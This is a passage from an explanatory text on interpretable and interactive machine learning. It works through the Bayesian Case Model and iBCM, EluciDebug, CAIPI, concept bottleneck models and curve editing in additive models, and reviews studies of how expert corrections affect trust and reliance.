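P(ωₛⱼ = 1) / P(ωₛⱼ = 0) = q / (1 − q) × E

where q is the probability, before looking at the data, that a feature is important. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.8, which gives prior odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. E is the evidence from the data:

E = [B(g₁ + n) / B(g₁)] / [B(g₀ + n) / B(g₀)]

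B is the Beta function, n holds the real counts, and g₁ and g₀ are the imaginary counts for an important and an unimportant feature. The top half is the probability of the group's actual values if the feature is important, and the bottom half is their probability if it isn't. The table applies the formula to a group of ten recipes whose prototype contains chili powder.

| Recipes in the group with chili powder | Evidence E | Probability that chili powder is important |
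|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 9.2 | 0.97 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

One exception does little harm, but three are nearly enough to rule the feature out.

A similar calculation assigns recipes to groups, one feature at a time. The probability that a feature belongs to group s is proportional to the product of two numbers. The first is α/S plus the number of the recipe's other features already in the group, where α is a constant and S is the number of groups, which someone has to choose in advance. The second is the share of the group that has the recipe's value for this feature, including the imaginary counts. Because each feature is assigned separately, an item can belong partly to several groups. For example, a person's film record might combine the horror films of one prototype with the action films of another.

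Kim and colleagues compared the accuracy of these readable groups with LDA's by using both as inputs to a standard classifier. The classifier reached 77% accuracy with BCM's groups on a sample with 70 images of each digit, and 76% with LDA's on the full collection. This suggests that using examples did not reduce accuracy relative to LDA, the only method in the comparison.

Groups that are a good statistical fit aren't always the ones people want. In the thesis, Kim describes one digit group as a mixture of 3s and 5s, which have ink in many of the same places. Anyone sorting mail by postal code would need to separate them.

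### The recipe experiment

To test whether prototypes help people understand groups, Kim and colleagues asked 24 people to classify recipes. Each person saw the ingredients of 16 recipes, but not their names or instructions, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six groups. For eight recipes, the ingredients of a BCM prototype represented each group. For the other eight, LDA's most probable ingredients represented each group, in a list as long as the matching prototype's. Half the participants began with BCM and half with LDA.

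People chose the right group 85.9% of the time with BCM and 71.3% with LDA. The comparison seems fair to LDA, because the researchers reran LDA from different starting points until they could recognize the true groups in its output. Kim and another person had labeled the correct answers by hand and agreed on every recipe.

The p-value that Kim and colleagues report, far below 0.001, is unreliable because their test appears to treat all 384 answers as independent. The percentages correspond to about 165 and 137 correct answers out of 192 each, and a chi-squared test that assumes independence gives 12.16, almost exactly the published 12.15. But each person gave 16 of those answers, and someone who cooks a lot would tend to get many of them right. The gap of nearly 15 points is still substantial.

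Participants saw the prototypes without their subspaces, so the experiment didn't test whether marking the important features also helps. The gain came from showing a complete recipe instead of a list of probable ingredients. A complete recipe may be easier to recognize because its ingredients belong to one dish, while the list can mix ingredients from several.

People took about 32 seconds per question with either method, and their questionnaires showed no significant preference for BCM. Kim and colleagues infer that participants didn't realize they were doing better with it. People's opinions of an explanation can evidently fail to reflect a large difference in how well they use it. This matters for the interactive version, because Kim evaluated it mainly by asking people what they thought.

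The participants weren't domain experts. Kim and colleagues chose recipes because the task needed no special training. A cook who already knew the dishes might have done well with LDA's lists, or might have gained even more from the prototypes.

### From a correction to a new grouping

The interactive version, iBCM, shows one row for each group. The prototype is on the left with its features beside it, and a star marks each important feature. A user can click a feature to make it important or unimportant, or pick another item as the prototype. For every change, the user states whether they are "somewhat confident" or "very confident," then presses a button to recalculate the groups.

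The program handles a correction in three steps, which Kim and colleagues call listening to users, propagating their feedback, and listening to data. In the first step, the stated confidence determines what the program changes. "Somewhat confident" feedback changes only the prior probability of importance. BCM has a single q for all features, but iBCM has a separate one for each feature f of each group s:

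qₛf = min(1, H × q₀) if the user gave "somewhat confident" feedback on that feature
qₛf = q₀ otherwise

Here q₀ is 0.8 and H is a constant greater than 1. "Very confident" feedback skips the prior and fixes the result:

ωₛf = the value the user chose

The second step gives the sampling a new starting point. Gibbs sampling may settle on a grouping close to the one it started from, so a correction alone might not move it far enough. The program therefore reassigns the features of all the items:

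zᵢf = s if item i has the prototype's value for a feature the user changed in group s
zᵢf = a random group from 1 to S otherwise

If a teacher marks a `while` loop as important to a group, the model moves that feature into the group at once for every solution that has a `while` loop.

In the third step, the program runs Gibbs sampling again from this starting point. If the user was "somewhat confident" in the feedback, it recalculates both the important features and the groups, so the data can override the user's suggestion. If the user was "very confident", it keeps the user's choice of features and recalculates only the groups.

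Suppose the teacher is somewhat confident that `assert`, a Python command for checking a condition, is important to a group. Neither the technical report nor the thesis gives the value of H, so this example uses 1.2. The prior probability rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and the prior odds rise from 4 to 24. It keeps the evidence E fixed to simplify the arithmetic, although in the program E changes as solutions move between groups.

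| Evidence E from the data | Odds without feedback | Probability without feedback | Odds with feedback | Probability with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

With evidence of 0.1, the teacher's opinion is enough to make `assert` important. In a group of ten solutions, evidence of that size would mean that seven or eight contain the command. With evidence of 0.02, the feature probably remains unimportant, and the program displays a message pointing out the disagreement. The message explains that teachers who feel strongly can give the same feedback again with high confidence. If they do, the program applies their choice regardless of the evidence.

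An expert can be very confident and wrong. Kim's example is a person who insists on grouping films by length when the films don't form sensible groups that way. The program follows the instruction, and the result may not be what the person expected. It then generates an explanation from the new groups, for example that the items in a group differ on one feature but mostly share another. It can also use the formula for E to report that an unmarked feature seems more important than the marked ones. This resembles the second-guessing in TEIRESIAS, except that the program compares the expert's suggestion with the data instead of with rules that other experts wrote.

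### Gaps in the formulas

Whether the two levels of confidence have different effects depends on H. With q₀ at 0.8, any H of 1.25 or more makes H × q₀ at least 1, so the formula sets q to 1. The prior odds are then infinite, and no evidence can outweigh them. "Somewhat confident" feedback would have the same effect on that feature as "very confident" feedback. Because the value of H is unpublished, it isn't clear how far the data could override "somewhat confident" feedback in Kim's experiments.

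The printed formula also raises q for any "somewhat confident" feedback, even feedback that a feature is *not* important, which should lower q. The program evidently accepted such feedback, because the technical report's sample message is addressed to a user who had called a feature unimportant. The software may have handled it correctly with a rule that the report leaves out, such as multiplying q by a number below 1. Halving q to 0.4, for instance, would cut the prior odds from 4 to about 0.67. The rule for the second step has the same gap. As written, it moves matching items into the group even when the user has just said that the feature doesn't matter there.

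Kim also notes in the thesis that users can't add a group, because the number of groups is fixed, and that a correction applies only to the current grouping. A teacher who wanted to use the same preference to group next year's homework would have to enter it again, unless someone extended the program to store it.

### Sorting shapes

The first experiment with iBCM tested whether people could get the groups they wanted. Kim and colleagues gave 24 people sets of simple shapes that differed in two or three features, such as triangle or circle and red or yellow. After a practice question, each person worked through eight conditions. Four used two features with two or three groups, and four used three features with four or five groups. Half of the sets were balanced, with equal numbers of each kind of shape.

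In each condition, people first said how they wanted to group the shapes. They then saw a grouping from ordinary BCM and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they wanted. They corrected it with iBCM until they were satisfied, then rated the result. They could recalculate up to 50 times, and the most anyone used was 31.

In all eight conditions, the final ratings were significantly higher (p < 0.001). Kim and colleagues conclude that iBCM gave people more satisfying results and that greater complexity didn't make it less effective.

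The statistics behind this don't fit the description of the experiment. Kim and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in rating by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. The test value z is largest when every rating goes up. It then equals the sum of the ranks divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which cannot exceed the square root of the number of pairs. For 24 people with one pair of ratings each, the limit is √24, or about 4.9. The published values range from 6.08 to 6.13, and 6.13 would require at least 38 pairs, so it is unclear what Kim and colleagues counted as a pair. The caption of the table that lists the conditions also describes four groups of four participants, which makes 16 people, not 24.

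The improvement is easy to believe, since people could keep changing the groups until they liked them. Its size is unknown because Kim and colleagues published only the test values, not the average ratings. For the same reason, the eight similar z values are weak evidence that complexity had no effect. The z values would also be similar if everyone's rating rose by three points on the easy sets and one point on the hard ones.

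The experiment also didn't test the situation that makes iBCM interesting, in which the program displays evidence against what the user wants. The researchers built the sets so that several groupings were equally good by the model's own measure, so a person who preferred to sort by color when the program had sorted by shape was asking for a grouping the data supported just as well. The experiment shows that people can steer the program when the data are neutral, but not whether they would reconsider or simply click "very confident" when the data are against them.

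### Three teachers try the program

Teachers of introductory Python were the first domain experts to use iBCM. In one exercise, their students wrote a function that multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. They used `for` loops, `while` loops or a single line of code, and some first checked that the lists had the same length.

Raw programs make poor input for clustering, because two students can write the same solution with different variable names. Kim and colleagues therefore prepared the solutions with a program called OverCode, described in detail in Glassman's *Clustering and Visualizing Solution Variation in Massive Programming Classes* (2016). OverCode runs each solution on a test case and records the values that every variable takes. If one student's `i` and another's `k` both go from 0 to 1 to 2, OverCode treats them as the same variable and gives both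 the most common name. In one course, a single cleaned-up solution stood for 1,538 student solutions. For iBCM, Kim and colleagues turned each solution into a list of yes-or-no features recording whether it contained particular variables and Python keywords.

In the pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked three teachers to write a grading guide and helpful comments for students. The teachers worked with the students' raw solutions, with OverCode's cleaned-up versions, and with iBCM running on those versions. They reported that iBCM let them give feedback on a larger share of the solutions. One teacher liked starting from three prototypes instead of a long stream of code, and being able to search for another prototype when one was unsuitable.

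The pilot involved only three teachers and gave no counts of the solutions they covered, so it is useful mainly for what it revealed about the program. A single solution that didn't fit its group was enough to confuse the teachers. Kim and colleagues suggest introducing the program as a tool for discovery rather than organization, so that people expect imperfect groups. This might help a teacher looking for ideas, but a teacher who wants to send one comment to a whole group needs the solutions in it to belong together.

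The teachers also wanted to work with the structure of the code instead of its keywords. An expert can only mark features that the program already has, and someone must choose those in advance. A doctor using such a program on the flu camera's records would have the same problem if the feature that distinguished flu follicles from COVID-19 follicles wasn't in the data.

Some of the benefit may not have required clustering. One teacher enjoyed picking keywords and updating the groups to see how common those keywords were, and another missed this ability in the versions without iBCM. A search box that counted the solutions containing a keyword would have given them this information directly.

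### Twelve teachers and 554 solutions

The thesis reports a larger study with a stronger baseline. Kim invited 12 people who had taught introductory Python to explore 554 student solutions, using iBCM in one condition and ordinary BCM in the other. The ordinary BCM had a button that replaced the current grouping with one of 30 that Kim had prepared by starting the sampling from different random points. Teachers could therefore look for a better grouping with either tool, but only iBCM let them specify what they wanted changed.

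Their task was to prepare a homework review session by listing all the approaches students had taken. After one practice problem, each teacher worked on four problems, two with each tool. They had two minutes to think of their own solutions and then ten minutes to explore the students' work and write the list. They filled out the same survey after each pair of problems, comparing the tools on a five-point scale.

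Respondents favored iBCM by a statistically significant margin on 12 of the 15 survey questions. The thesis lists 11 of the questions, including all three without a significant result.

| What the teachers rated | p-value |
|---|---|
| Liking iBCM more than the rival | < 0.01 |
| More satisfaction with their own performance | < 0.01 |
| A larger contribution to completing the task | < 0.04 |
| More help in exploring the full range of submissions | < 0.001 |
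| More help in discovering different types of submissions | < 0.004 |
| More usefulness in identifying important features | < 0.008 |
| Usefulness of changing the important features | < 0.001 |
| Usefulness of changing the prototypes | < 0.008 |
| Relying more on iBCM to complete the task | 0.085 |
| Higher productivity | 0.09 |
| Seeing more different types of submissions | 0.35 |

The teachers clearly liked being able to change the groups, but it is less clear that this helped them find more types of submissions. They agreed that iBCM had helped them discover different types, though their answers about whether they had *seen* more types were much closer to neutral or more divided. Support for iBCM was weakest on this second question, which was the closest to the purpose of the task. The difference between the tools on that question wasn't significant, but with only 12 people, a real difference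 could easily fail to reach significance, so the result doesn't mean the tools were equal.

Some of the significant results may also be due to chance, because the survey had 15 questions, each tested separately. A common correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033 here. Only two of the listed results, on exploring the full range of submissions and on changing the important features, certainly meet that limit, with p below 0.001. Kim also doesn't say whether the test treated each teacher's two surveys as if they came from different people, and doesn't give average ratings, which would show how strong the preferences were.

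The teachers' written comments suggest that iBCM helped them but may also have had drawbacks. One said that iBCM let them pull out representative examples and then skim each group for small differences. Another disliked having no control over the comparison system's groupings and never used the button that generated a new one. But a teacher also wrote that the comparison system had made them look through all the groups and read the code properly, and one reported having "fewer insights (but I was more sure of them)" with it.

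A teacher who uses iBCM chooses which features count, so the new groups partly reflect what the teacher already had in mind. If they mark `while` as important, they will get a neat group of `while` loops and may think that loops are what separates the students. An approach they hadn't thought of could stay hidden inside a group. The survey couldn't settle whether the teacher with fewer but surer insights had read more carefully or just missed things.

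Kim could have gotten some evidence on this by comparing the teachers' lists with the approaches actually present in the 554 solutions and counting how many each teacher had found, missed or misunderstood. The thesis reports only the survey and the comments, so we don't know how good the discoveries were. Such measurements were practical, since one of Glassman's studies of OverCode on its own measured the percentage of student solutions that a teacher's feedback covered. Kim had also already seen that opinion and performance can differ widely, because participants in the recipe experiment were much more accurate with BCM but did not prefer it.

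The studies of iBCM didn't measure trust either. Teachers were asked in the survey whether they had relied more on iBCM, and this was one of the three questions without a significant result. The survey didn't record what they did when a group was misleading. Warranted trust would also be hard to measure in this setting, because a grouping of homework can be useful to one teacher and useless to another without being wrong. Researchers can measure it for flu diagnoses by checking whether doctors trust the correct ones more.

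For the same reason, iBCM wouldn't have solved the problem with the pneumonia model. A doctor could have used it to mark asthma as important and group the patients with asthma together, but iBCM doesn't predict the risk of death, so the doctor would have had no prediction to correct. If the hospital had then used the groups as inputs to a classifier, the classifier would still have learned from the records that few of these patients died. Kim proposes extending the method to classifiers by letting users examine the cases that a classifier gets wrong. Most of the patients with asthma would not have been among those cases, because the model correctly predicted that they would survive.

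## Other ways for experts to correct a model

The asthma pattern mostly led to accurate predictions, so to change a pattern like it, a doctor has to correct the model's reasons as well as its answers. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Method | What the expert sees | What the expert changes | What the program does with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting word weights | Every word the classifier uses, with bars for its importance | The list of words and the height of the bars | Recalculates all its predictions |
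| Marking a reason as wrong | One prediction and the features behind it | Which of those features should count | Retrains the model to depend less on the marked features |
| Correcting a concept | Findings the model has made on the way to its prediction | The value of a finding for one case | Recalculates the prediction for that case |
| Redrawing a curve | How each input raises or lowers the risk | The shape of the curve | Applies the new curve to every later case |

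### Adjusting how much a word counts

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer whose email program sorts her messages into folders. She wants a colleague's messages to go to her sports folder if they mention hockey and to her project folder if they concern their work. She could teach the program by moving messages herself, but it might learn to sort by sender instead of topic, and the hockey season might end before she had moved enough messages to teach it the difference.

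The program EluciDebug lets users specify directly which words matter to a classifier that sorts messages into two folders. A panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words, drag the bars up or down, and undo any change. After each change, arrows show which predictions have become more or less confident, and a gray background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed.

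The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which treats each word as separate evidence. For each folder c, it calculates

P(c | message) ∝ P(c) × Π P(w | c)ⁿ

Here ∝ means "is proportional to," P(c) is the share of the training messages that are in folder c, and n is the number of times word w occurs in the message. The probability of a word is

P(w | c) = (p + F) / T

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. p is the number of imaginary occurrences added for the word, usually one, much like the imaginary counts the Bayesian Case Model gives its groups. Dragging a bar changes p. T is the total of real and imaginary occurrences for all the words the classifier uses.

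Suppose "goalie" occurs four times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, and T is 100 for both. With p = 1, the word's probability is 5/100 for hockey and 1/100 for baseball, so each occurrence multiplies the odds of hockey by five. If the user drags the hockey bar up until p is 9, the word's probability for hockey becomes 13/108, and each occurrence multiplies the odds by about twelve. If the folders are the same size and a message contains "goalie" once and no other known words, the predicted probability of hockey rises from 83% to 92%.

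As the user labels more messages, F grows, so a fixed p would matter less. EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling p to keep its ratio to F. If "goalie" later occurs 40 times in the hockey folder, p rises from 9 to 90. Kulesza and colleagues wanted the program always to act on users' feedback, since people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it. The drawback is that a user's mistaken opinion keeps its influence despite any amount of contrary evidence, unless the user notices the mistake and corrects it. In Kim's iBCM, by contrast, the data can override a correction that the user is only "somewhat confident" about.

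Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The classifier started with ten labeled messages about hockey or baseball, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions on another 1,185 as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could improve the classifier only by labeling messages.

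People with the full program added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They labeled 47 messages, compared with 182 in the group that only labeled messages. Their classifiers ended with an average F1 of 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.77 for the other group. Each of their actions improved F1 about twice as much as an action by the other group.

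Part of that advantage arose because the other group couldn't add words to the classifier. EluciDebug chose only ten words for it, to keep the display simple. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained all the classifiers on every word in the messages that each person had labeled. The group that only labeled messages then reached 0.94, and the group with the full program reached 0.87. This second comparison favors the group that only labeled messages, because it discards the other group's corrections to words. Together the results suggest that word corrections help most when labels are scarce, and that labeling many messages can work better when labeling is quick. Scarce labels are probably the more common situation in hospitals, where each label might require a specialist or a laboratory test.

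People who had used the full program also scored higher on a test of how the classifier worked (15.8 out of 24 points, against 10.4). About three quarters of the difference came from questions about words that affected the predictions without an obvious connection to the topic. An expert needs to recognize such words to find a spurious correlation. But only the full-program group had a list of the classifier's important words in front of them during the test, so they may have taken some of their answers from it. Neither group understood well that the size of a folder also affects predictions. The full-program group averaged 1.8 out of 8 points on this and the other group 0.6, although the full program displayed the folder sizes with every explanation.

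With EluciDebug's bars, a user can keep a word and change its effect, which is a more precise correction than deleting the word, as the crowd workers did with the newsgroup classifier. The bars work because a naive Bayes model has a separate number for each word. A neural network has no single number for "goalie," so people need another way to correct it.

### Marking a reason as wrong

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes CAIPI, a method that works with any classifier. As in active learning, CAIPI selects cases for a person to label, but it also shows the person the classifier's prediction for each case and a LIME explanation of that prediction.

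In CAIPI, if the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label, as in ordinary active learning. If both the prediction and the explanation are right, the person doesn't need to correct anything. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the features that should not have counted. Ordinary active learning cannot use this feedback, because the label is already correct.

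CAIPI turns the marks into new training cases, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. For each marked feature, it makes c copies of the case with the same label and changes only that feature, for instance to a random value. If the user marks four features and c is 3, CAIPI adds 12 cases. In a photograph of a wolf in snow, a user would mark the snow, and CAIPI would add copies with something else in those patches, still labeled "wolf."

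A linear model shows why this works. Suppose two copies differ only in a marked feature, by an amount d. If the feature's weight is w, their scores differ by w × d. Training pushes the model to give both copies the same score, which requires w to be zero. In practice, training usually only brings w close to zero.

For neural networks, a program can apply the same correction without making copies. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Their method adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. In simplified form, the new loss is

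Σᵢ error(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xᵢⱼ)²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where yᵢ is the correct answer for case i and f(xᵢ) is the model's output. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked feature j as irrelevant in case i, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the output changes when that feature changes slightly. A marked feature with a derivative of 3 adds 9λ to the loss. If training reduces the derivative to 1, the feature adds only λ. With a larger λ, the model follows the expert's marks more closely but is less accurate on the training data.

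The method requires a differentiable model, which rules out random forests. It also limits only the model's response to small changes in a feature. A model could respond very little to slight changes around "no asthma" and around "asthma" yet give quite different outputs for the two, and the penalty would still be small.

Teso and Kersting compared the two methods on 70,000 images of fashion products. They put a small patch in a corner of each image. The patch's shade depended on the type of product in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained without corrections learned to rely on the patch and classified only 48% of the test images correctly. One counterexample for each training image raised this to 82%. The derivative penalty raised it to 85%, and using more counterexamples per image raised it slightly higher.

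These gains are large, but they came from a simulated expert that marked the patch perfectly in every training image. No doctor would mark tens of thousands of X-rays, and real experts would miss some faults and mark some useful features by mistake. The experiment shows that accurate marks can repair a model, but not how many a person would need to make.

Another experiment used small colored images designed so that two different rules always gave the same answer. Positive images had both four corners of the same color and three differently colored pixels in the top middle, and negative images had neither. Labels alone could not show a model which rule the teacher had in mind, but correcting the model's explanations steered one classifier toward whichever rule the simulated teacher preferred. The corrections had little effect on a second classifier, which tended to spread its weight over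 many features. The effect of an expert's correction therefore also depends on whether the model can represent what the expert means.

Teso and Kersting also tested CAIPI on the posts about atheism and Christianity, with the headers removed. Throughout training, the classifier's explanations contained more of the relevant words with corrections than without them. A statistical method had chosen which words counted as relevant, so the test shows that the classifier followed the corrections, but not that an expert would have approved of the result.

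CAIPI also inherits LIME's weaknesses. If LIME leaves a bad feature out of an explanation, the expert can't mark it. LIME's explanations also vary between runs, which Teso and Kersting reduced by running it ten times and keeping the features it chose most often.

Marking features would have only partly fixed the pneumonia model. If a doctor had marked "asthma" for a patient who survived, CAIPI would have added copies of the patient with and without asthma, all labeled "survived," and the model would have learned to ignore asthma. But the doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the model would not have learned this.

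### Correcting a concept or redrawing a curve

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of findings that people have names for, then uses only those findings to make its prediction. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might estimate how much the joint space has narrowed and how large the bone spurs are. A radiologist who disagrees with one of these estimates can replace it, and the model recalculates the grade.

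Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model calculates severity as

0.5 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

If the model gives narrowing a score of 1 and spurs a score of 2, the severity is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1. The radiologist looks at the image and changes the narrowing score to 2, which raises the severity to 2.9. Radiologists can make this correction with a skill they already use in their job, reading joint spaces. But the correction applies to only one patient, and the model will make the same mistake on the next similar knee unless someone also retrains it.

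The findings may also carry information that their names don't suggest. If the model can give narrowing any value, training may teach it to use 1.3 instead of 1.0 for images from a particular machine, because that machine's patients tend to have worse arthritis. The radiologist would see a reasonable estimate of narrowing and have no reason to suspect this. Replacing 1.3 with 2 would also remove the information about the machine, so the change in the prediction wouldn't be due to narrowing alone. Restricting each finding to a few fixed values leaves less room for hidden information, but may make the model less accurate if the named findings don't cover everything that matters.

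With an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, experts can change a pattern for all patients by redrawing its curve. A doctor can make asthma raise the predicted risk instead of lowering it, a correction that CAIPI couldn't make, but it is hard to decide by how much. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 to the logarithm of the odds of death, and a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 10%. Changing the contribution to 0 raises the predicted risk to about 15%, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 23%. A hospital that admitted patients above 20% would send this patient home after the first edit and admit them after the second.

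The hospital's records can't show which value is right, because they cover only how patients with asthma fared with prompt treatment. For the same reason, even a perfect correction would probably make the model look less accurate on held-out patients. A harmful edit would probably do the same. If an expert misread a curve, as a cardiologist might misread the pneumonia model's curve for heart rate, the usual test couldn't distinguish the resulting error from a repair. Checking the edit would require other evidence, such as studies of patients whose treatment was delayed.

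### When corrections lower trust

Teso and Kersting also studied how explanations affect trust while someone else teaches a model. They asked 17 students to watch three sessions in which a program learned to classify small black-and-white images. Each session used the same images, predictions and labels, with three wrong predictions followed by two right ones. One session had no explanations, another had explanations that eventually highlighted the two pixels that mattered, and the other had explanations that never did.

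| Students who answered yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations became correct | Explanations stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program learn to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The students evidently paid attention to the reasons as well as the predictions, and wrong reasons affected their judgment more than right ones did. The group was small, though, and everyone watched all three sessions, which made the sessions easy to compare. The students also didn't correct anything themselves.

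Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested whether giving a model feedback affects people's trust in it. They had 153 crowd workers check a program that was supposed to draw boxes around human faces in 90 photographs. The program was fake, and its results were the same whatever the workers did. All the workers said whether each result was right. One group also corrected the errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the program would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs.

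For some participants, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds. For others it stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. In all three conditions, people who made corrections trusted the program less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. The effect on trust was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust the program more if it seemed to improve after their corrections and less if it didn't.

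People had noticed when the program improved, and those who saw it improve agreed more strongly than those whose program stayed the same that it was using their corrections properly. Their trust still wasn't detectably higher, even though by the end their program made a third as many errors as the one that had deteriorated. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked specificity, because it didn't reflect what the program could do at that moment.

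Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes the error easier to remember. Participants could confirm a correct result with one click, but to correct an error they had to study the picture and redraw the boxes. They may also have found this work annoying. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the work from that of believing the program was learning, because only the group that made corrections was told about the learning.

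The follow-up study *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) kept the program's accuracy at 80% and independently varied whether people corrected the boxes and whether they were told the program would learn. Neither had a significant effect on trust among the 107 participants, though those who corrected boxes perceived a greater decline in the program's performance than the others did. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered trust, but the results show no significant effect on trust in this experiment or the two that followed it.

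This result weakens the 2020 finding but doesn't refute it, since a smaller experiment can easily miss a small effect. The experiment was also not fully independent, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused the data from two of the 2020 groups and recruited new people only for the other two.

The two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 computer science students, used a classifier that decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks. It showed the five words that had contributed most to each prediction. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the predictions and rated the words, and some also replaced the words with better ones. EluciDebug's users and the crowd workers who repaired the newsgroup classifier did something similar, but the textbook classifier only appeared to learn. The three groups did not differ significantly in their trust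 or estimates of accuracy.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the type of correction explains the contrast with the photographs. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so the person is just fixing a faulty machine's errors. Which five words best identify a history book is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the program to use the person's own judgment. They acknowledge that they didn't vary the type of correction directly, and that the text program gave explanations while the face detector did not. Effort could also account for the contrast. With the photographs, people did extra work only when there were errors, but they could improve the list of words for any passage, including those the program had classified correctly.

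In both experiments with text, all groups thought the classifier was getting more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Even people who had heard nothing about it learning thought so. With the photographs, people thought a program was getting worse when its accuracy stayed the same. Experts who have corrected a model therefore shouldn't rely on their impression of its accuracy to judge whether the corrections worked.

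### When a little control raises use

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people are much more willing to use a model if they can change its output. The researchers were looking for a remedy for *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and everyone knew that its predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Most participants had to choose in advance between the model's predictions and their own. When they couldn't change the model's predictions, only 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction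 by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

The second study, with 816 crowd workers, tested smaller limits on adjustments. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose the model. That rose to 71% when they could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. People who chose the model changed its predictions by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 2 changed them by an average of 1.33 percentiles.

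In both studies, people with some control made more accurate predictions than those without it, because more of them used the model, which usually did better than they did alone. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made a model's forecasts worse, so allowing only small adjustments also limits the damage.

These results are compatible with the finding that corrections lower trust, because the two groups of researchers measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues measured reliance, and they report no notable differences in participants' stated confidence in the model in the first two studies. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust but didn't have them choose whether to follow the program. A doctor who has just corrected several of a camera's diagnoses might trust the camera less and still prefer it to one whose diagnoses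 can't be changed.

Participants' experiences also differed between the two sets of experiments. In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose the model before they had seen it make any errors, and adjusting it was optional. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants saw 18 obvious errors and had to repair each one. In a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people completed a round of predictions, with or without control over the model, and then learned how well they had done. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe that it was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model for the next round. Control can therefore improve people's opinions of a model even after they learn about errors, at least when they aren't responsible for fixing them.

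Participants adjusted individual predictions, as a radiologist does by correcting a concept, but their adjustments did not change the model itself. The participants were students and crowd workers, and professionals with years of experience in the task might make better adjustments or be less satisfied with a limit of two percentiles.

A hospital could offer this small amount of control to get doctors to use a good model they have been refusing, but a company could also offer it to sell a bad model. The participants' model was better than most of them, so using it more improved their results, but being able to move a prediction by two percentiles gave them no evidence that the model was better. If control has the same effect when a model is worse than its users, it will increase over-reliance.

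## How professionals use predictions in experiments and at work

Getting people to use a model more helps only if they follow its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Researchers often measure trust by asking people to rate it or by counting how many of the model's predictions they accept, but neither measure shows whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

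Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients. Doctor A accepts 76 of the 80 correct diagnoses (95%) and 16 of the 20 wrong ones (80%). She follows the model for 92 patients and would probably say she trusts it, but whether the model is right makes little difference to what she does. Doctor B follows the model less often but is better at telling its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones.

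| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Overall acceptance | 92% | 76% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong diagnoses accepted) | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance (share of correct diagnoses rejected) | 5% | 10% |
| Most patients the doctor can get right | 80 | 88 |

The last row assumes that each patient has only one correct diagnosis. A doctor who rejects it misdiagnoses the patient, and rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't guarantee that she finds the right one. Doctor A can therefore diagnose at most 76 + 4 = 80 patients correctly, the same number as the model alone.

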